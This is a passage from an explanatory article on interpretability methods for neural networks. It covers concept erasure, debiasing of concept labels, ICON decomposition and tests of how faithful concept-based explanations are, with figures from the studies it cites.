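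Kumar and colleagues observed both effects in text classifiers. They trained the classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers couldn't have learned to use it. They then erased the concept by repeated projection, as in amnesic probing. One classifier had to recognize whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever the concept was correlated with the correct answer in the data used for erasure, accuracy eventually fell to chance. Stopping the erasure early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, a classifier that had ignored sentence length came to depend on it after erasure, and its predicted probabilities changed by about 25 percentage points when the length changed.

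He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If a concept and a class are associated, any erasure that makes the average activations the same with and without the concept, both overall and within each class, also removes the linear signal for the class. After the erasure above, the output for pictures with bicycles is 0.4 if there is a car and 1.6 if there isn't, so the car is still easy to detect in those pictures. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences within each class. In the street example, it removes $u_1$ and leaves the bicycle output unchanged, which correctly indicates that the network doesn't use cars. But it requires labels for both the concept and the class, and it doesn't protect other concepts correlated with the erased one.

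Erasure can also produce activations unlike any that real inputs produce. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) therefore restricts each edit to directions in which natural activations vary. Across 119 settings with text and images, its best version achieved state-of-the-art removal of concepts that nonlinear classifiers can detect. More realistic activations make the test fairer, but they don't show which of two correlated concepts a shared signal belongs to.

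### Correcting the concept labels

The confounder can also affect the labels themselves. In one bird photograph, the colour of the scene led an annotator to mark a pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, although the average for that species was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, model a concept label as

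$$c = f(y) + g(u) + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the class, $u$ is a hidden factor such as lighting, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If the hidden factor and the noise are independent of the class, then

$$E[c\mid y] = f(y) + \text{constant}.$$

They therefore replace each picture's concept label with the average for its class, train a network to predict these averages from the pictures, and predict the class from the network's output. An analyst could also use the averaged labels to fit a CAV. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3 per cent of the bird photographs, up from 39.5 per cent. Part of this gain may come from the new labels themselves, because a network can predict them by recognizing the species, as it could with the majority-vote labels for the bottleneck models.

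The method can correct for lighting that is unrelated to the species, but it makes things worse if the hidden factor also affects the class, as the street does. The average of $c_1$ for a given value of $c_2$ is $0.6\,c_2$, so the "debiased" car label is a scaled copy of the bicycle label.

### ICON decomposition

ICON decomposition, which Rane and colleagues published in August 2026, adjusts for all the labelled concepts at once. It measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. Let $H$ be the matrix of activations, with one row per picture, and let $C'$ contain the labels of all the concepts and the outcome. The method uses partial least squares to find two weight vectors of length 1 that maximize

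$$\text{cov}(Hu,\; C'v).$$

Here $C'v$ is a weighted combination of the labelled concepts, and $Hu$ is the matching combination of activations. The method subtracts this pair and finds the next one, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1 per cent.

It then divides the variance that each blend explains among the original concepts. The concept with the largest weight in the blend comes first, and each later concept gets only what the earlier ones left unexplained. The shares add up to 1 in every layer:

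$$\sum_k \text{importance}(c_k) + \text{unexplained share} = 1.$$

In the street example, the outcome comes first and fully explains the output, so the car correctly gets 0. But the rule always favours the dominant concept. If the output were $c_1 + c_2$, with cars and bicycles counting equally, whichever came first would get 80 per cent and the other 20 per cent. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine how to divide shared variance. They chose this rule to reduce false alarms.

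The first test of ICON used simulated images with 100 possible concepts, only 15 of which affected the picture. Intervening on each concept gave its true share of a layer's variance. ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the last two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. As irrelevant concepts became more correlated with relevant ones, linear probes gave them 8 to 12 times as much importance, while ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much.

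These results concern what a layer encodes, not whether the network uses it. In the earlier of the two hidden layers, between 72 and 84 per cent of the true importance belonged to concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the outcome. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend tracking a concept through the layers to see whether it is still present at the output. There, an ordinary regression method had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

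The second experiment used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers inserted the dark border of a microscope lens into 0 to 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures and trained a network on each version. Across these networks, ICON's importance for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent of the total for all the listed concepts and classes. (That total excludes the unexplained share, which was about 42 per cent at the output of one network with the lens shortcut.) The researchers also tested the network trained without the lens on pictures in which the lens was increasingly common among melanomas. In the last two layers, the lens's importance was less than 1 per cent according to ICON and up to 12 per cent according to the linear probe.

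In the third experiment, a network used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from others with 60.0 per cent accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues trained another network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, close to chance. This shows that there was little else in the scans to learn from, though it is only indirect evidence about what the first network used.

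For a network that predicts age, ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the output's variance to age and less than 1 per cent to all the other concepts together. The linear probe also ranked employment status, sex and income highly. A statistical test found that the predictions depended on ICON's top three concepts after age, but it didn't confirm any of the three that only the probe had ranked highly. The test adjusted only for age and the other selected concepts, so a concept outside that set could still explain the small effects it found.

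About 22 per cent of the age network's output was unexplained. A relevant concept may be missing from the list, or the network may encode a listed one nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. A missing concept can also inflate the importance of others. If the list for the street example contained cars but neither bicycles nor the outcome, the car would get $0.6^2 = 36$ per cent and the other 64 per cent would be unexplained. Including the outcome fixes this because the outcome is the bicycle. Including it wouldn't help if the network relied on an unlisted shortcut, such as helmets, that was more closely correlated with cars than with the outcome.

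### Measuring faithfulness

An analyst can also test a whole explanation at once by trying to compute the model's output from it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, study methods that find concept vectors without labels and give each vector an importance score. Measuring faithfulness requires a surrogate, a function that computes an output from the concepts. An explanation is faithful if the surrogate's outputs match the model's.

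A complex surrogate can make a poor explanation look faithful. The surrogate for the ConceptSHAP method includes a small neural network with about a million trained parameters, which can do much of the predicting. The surrogate for another method, ICE, rebuilds the activation vector from the concepts and passes it to the original head. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores, so those scores could be arbitrary without affecting its predictions.

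Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF, only multiplies and adds:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, P_k(h)$$

Here $P_k(h)$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the picture and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance for class $i$. They measure the difference between the resulting class probabilities $\hat p_i$ and the model's $p_i$ as $\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$, averaged over pictures. This is 0 for a perfect match and 1 at worst.

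To check the surrogates, they started with a perfect explanation, the weights of the model's own last layer, and gradually replaced it with random numbers. The error should start at 0 and rise:

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

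Only SURF behaved as it should. Kumar and Ahuja then used it to score seven methods on an object-recognition ResNet50, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
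| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One reason is that most of them find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class. In *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) point out that a vector that summarizes pictures of dogs isn't necessarily the direction the model uses to distinguish dogs from flowers.

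The verdict is probably too harsh on methods that usually pick the right class, because the error also depends on the scale of the importance scores, and many of these scores were never meant to be weights in a sum. For example, if a model with 101 classes gives one class an output of 10 and the others 0, that class has a probability of 0.995. Importance scores with the right proportions but half the size would still pick that class, but with a probability of 0.60, so the error would be 0.40.

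SURF also doesn't test whether the concepts are named correctly. If an analyst labelled the model's own weights for "bicycle" as "car", the explanation would still have an error of 0, so a faithful explanation can completely violate the one-concept assumption. SURF works only for the last layer, where the step to the output is linear.

### When an association is enough

Some audits don't need to show that a model uses a concept. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares the activation vectors of chest X-rays, so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The hospital doesn't want recipients to learn which patients have had a chest tube. If recipients can decode this from the vectors, that is harmful whether or not any model uses the tube for its diagnosis.

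Even then, the auditor has to measure the right association. After erasure with LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure could still look safe, because an attacker who had only the vectors was worse at identifying patients with tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

Associations also help auditors decide what to test. Rane and colleagues describe ICON as a screening method whose findings need targeted follow-up tests. ICON needs a few hundred labelled examples and no edited images, so an auditor with 30 candidate concepts can use it to choose which ones to test causally when testing them all would be impractical.

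An association in the training data can be a reason for concern even if the current network doesn't use it. In the experiment with coloured bars, the network didn't use colour when 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical ones were red, but it did when those figures were 98 and 2 per cent. An auditor who reported the weaker association would be right to recommend more balanced data before anyone retrained the network, but shouldn't claim that the current network used colour.
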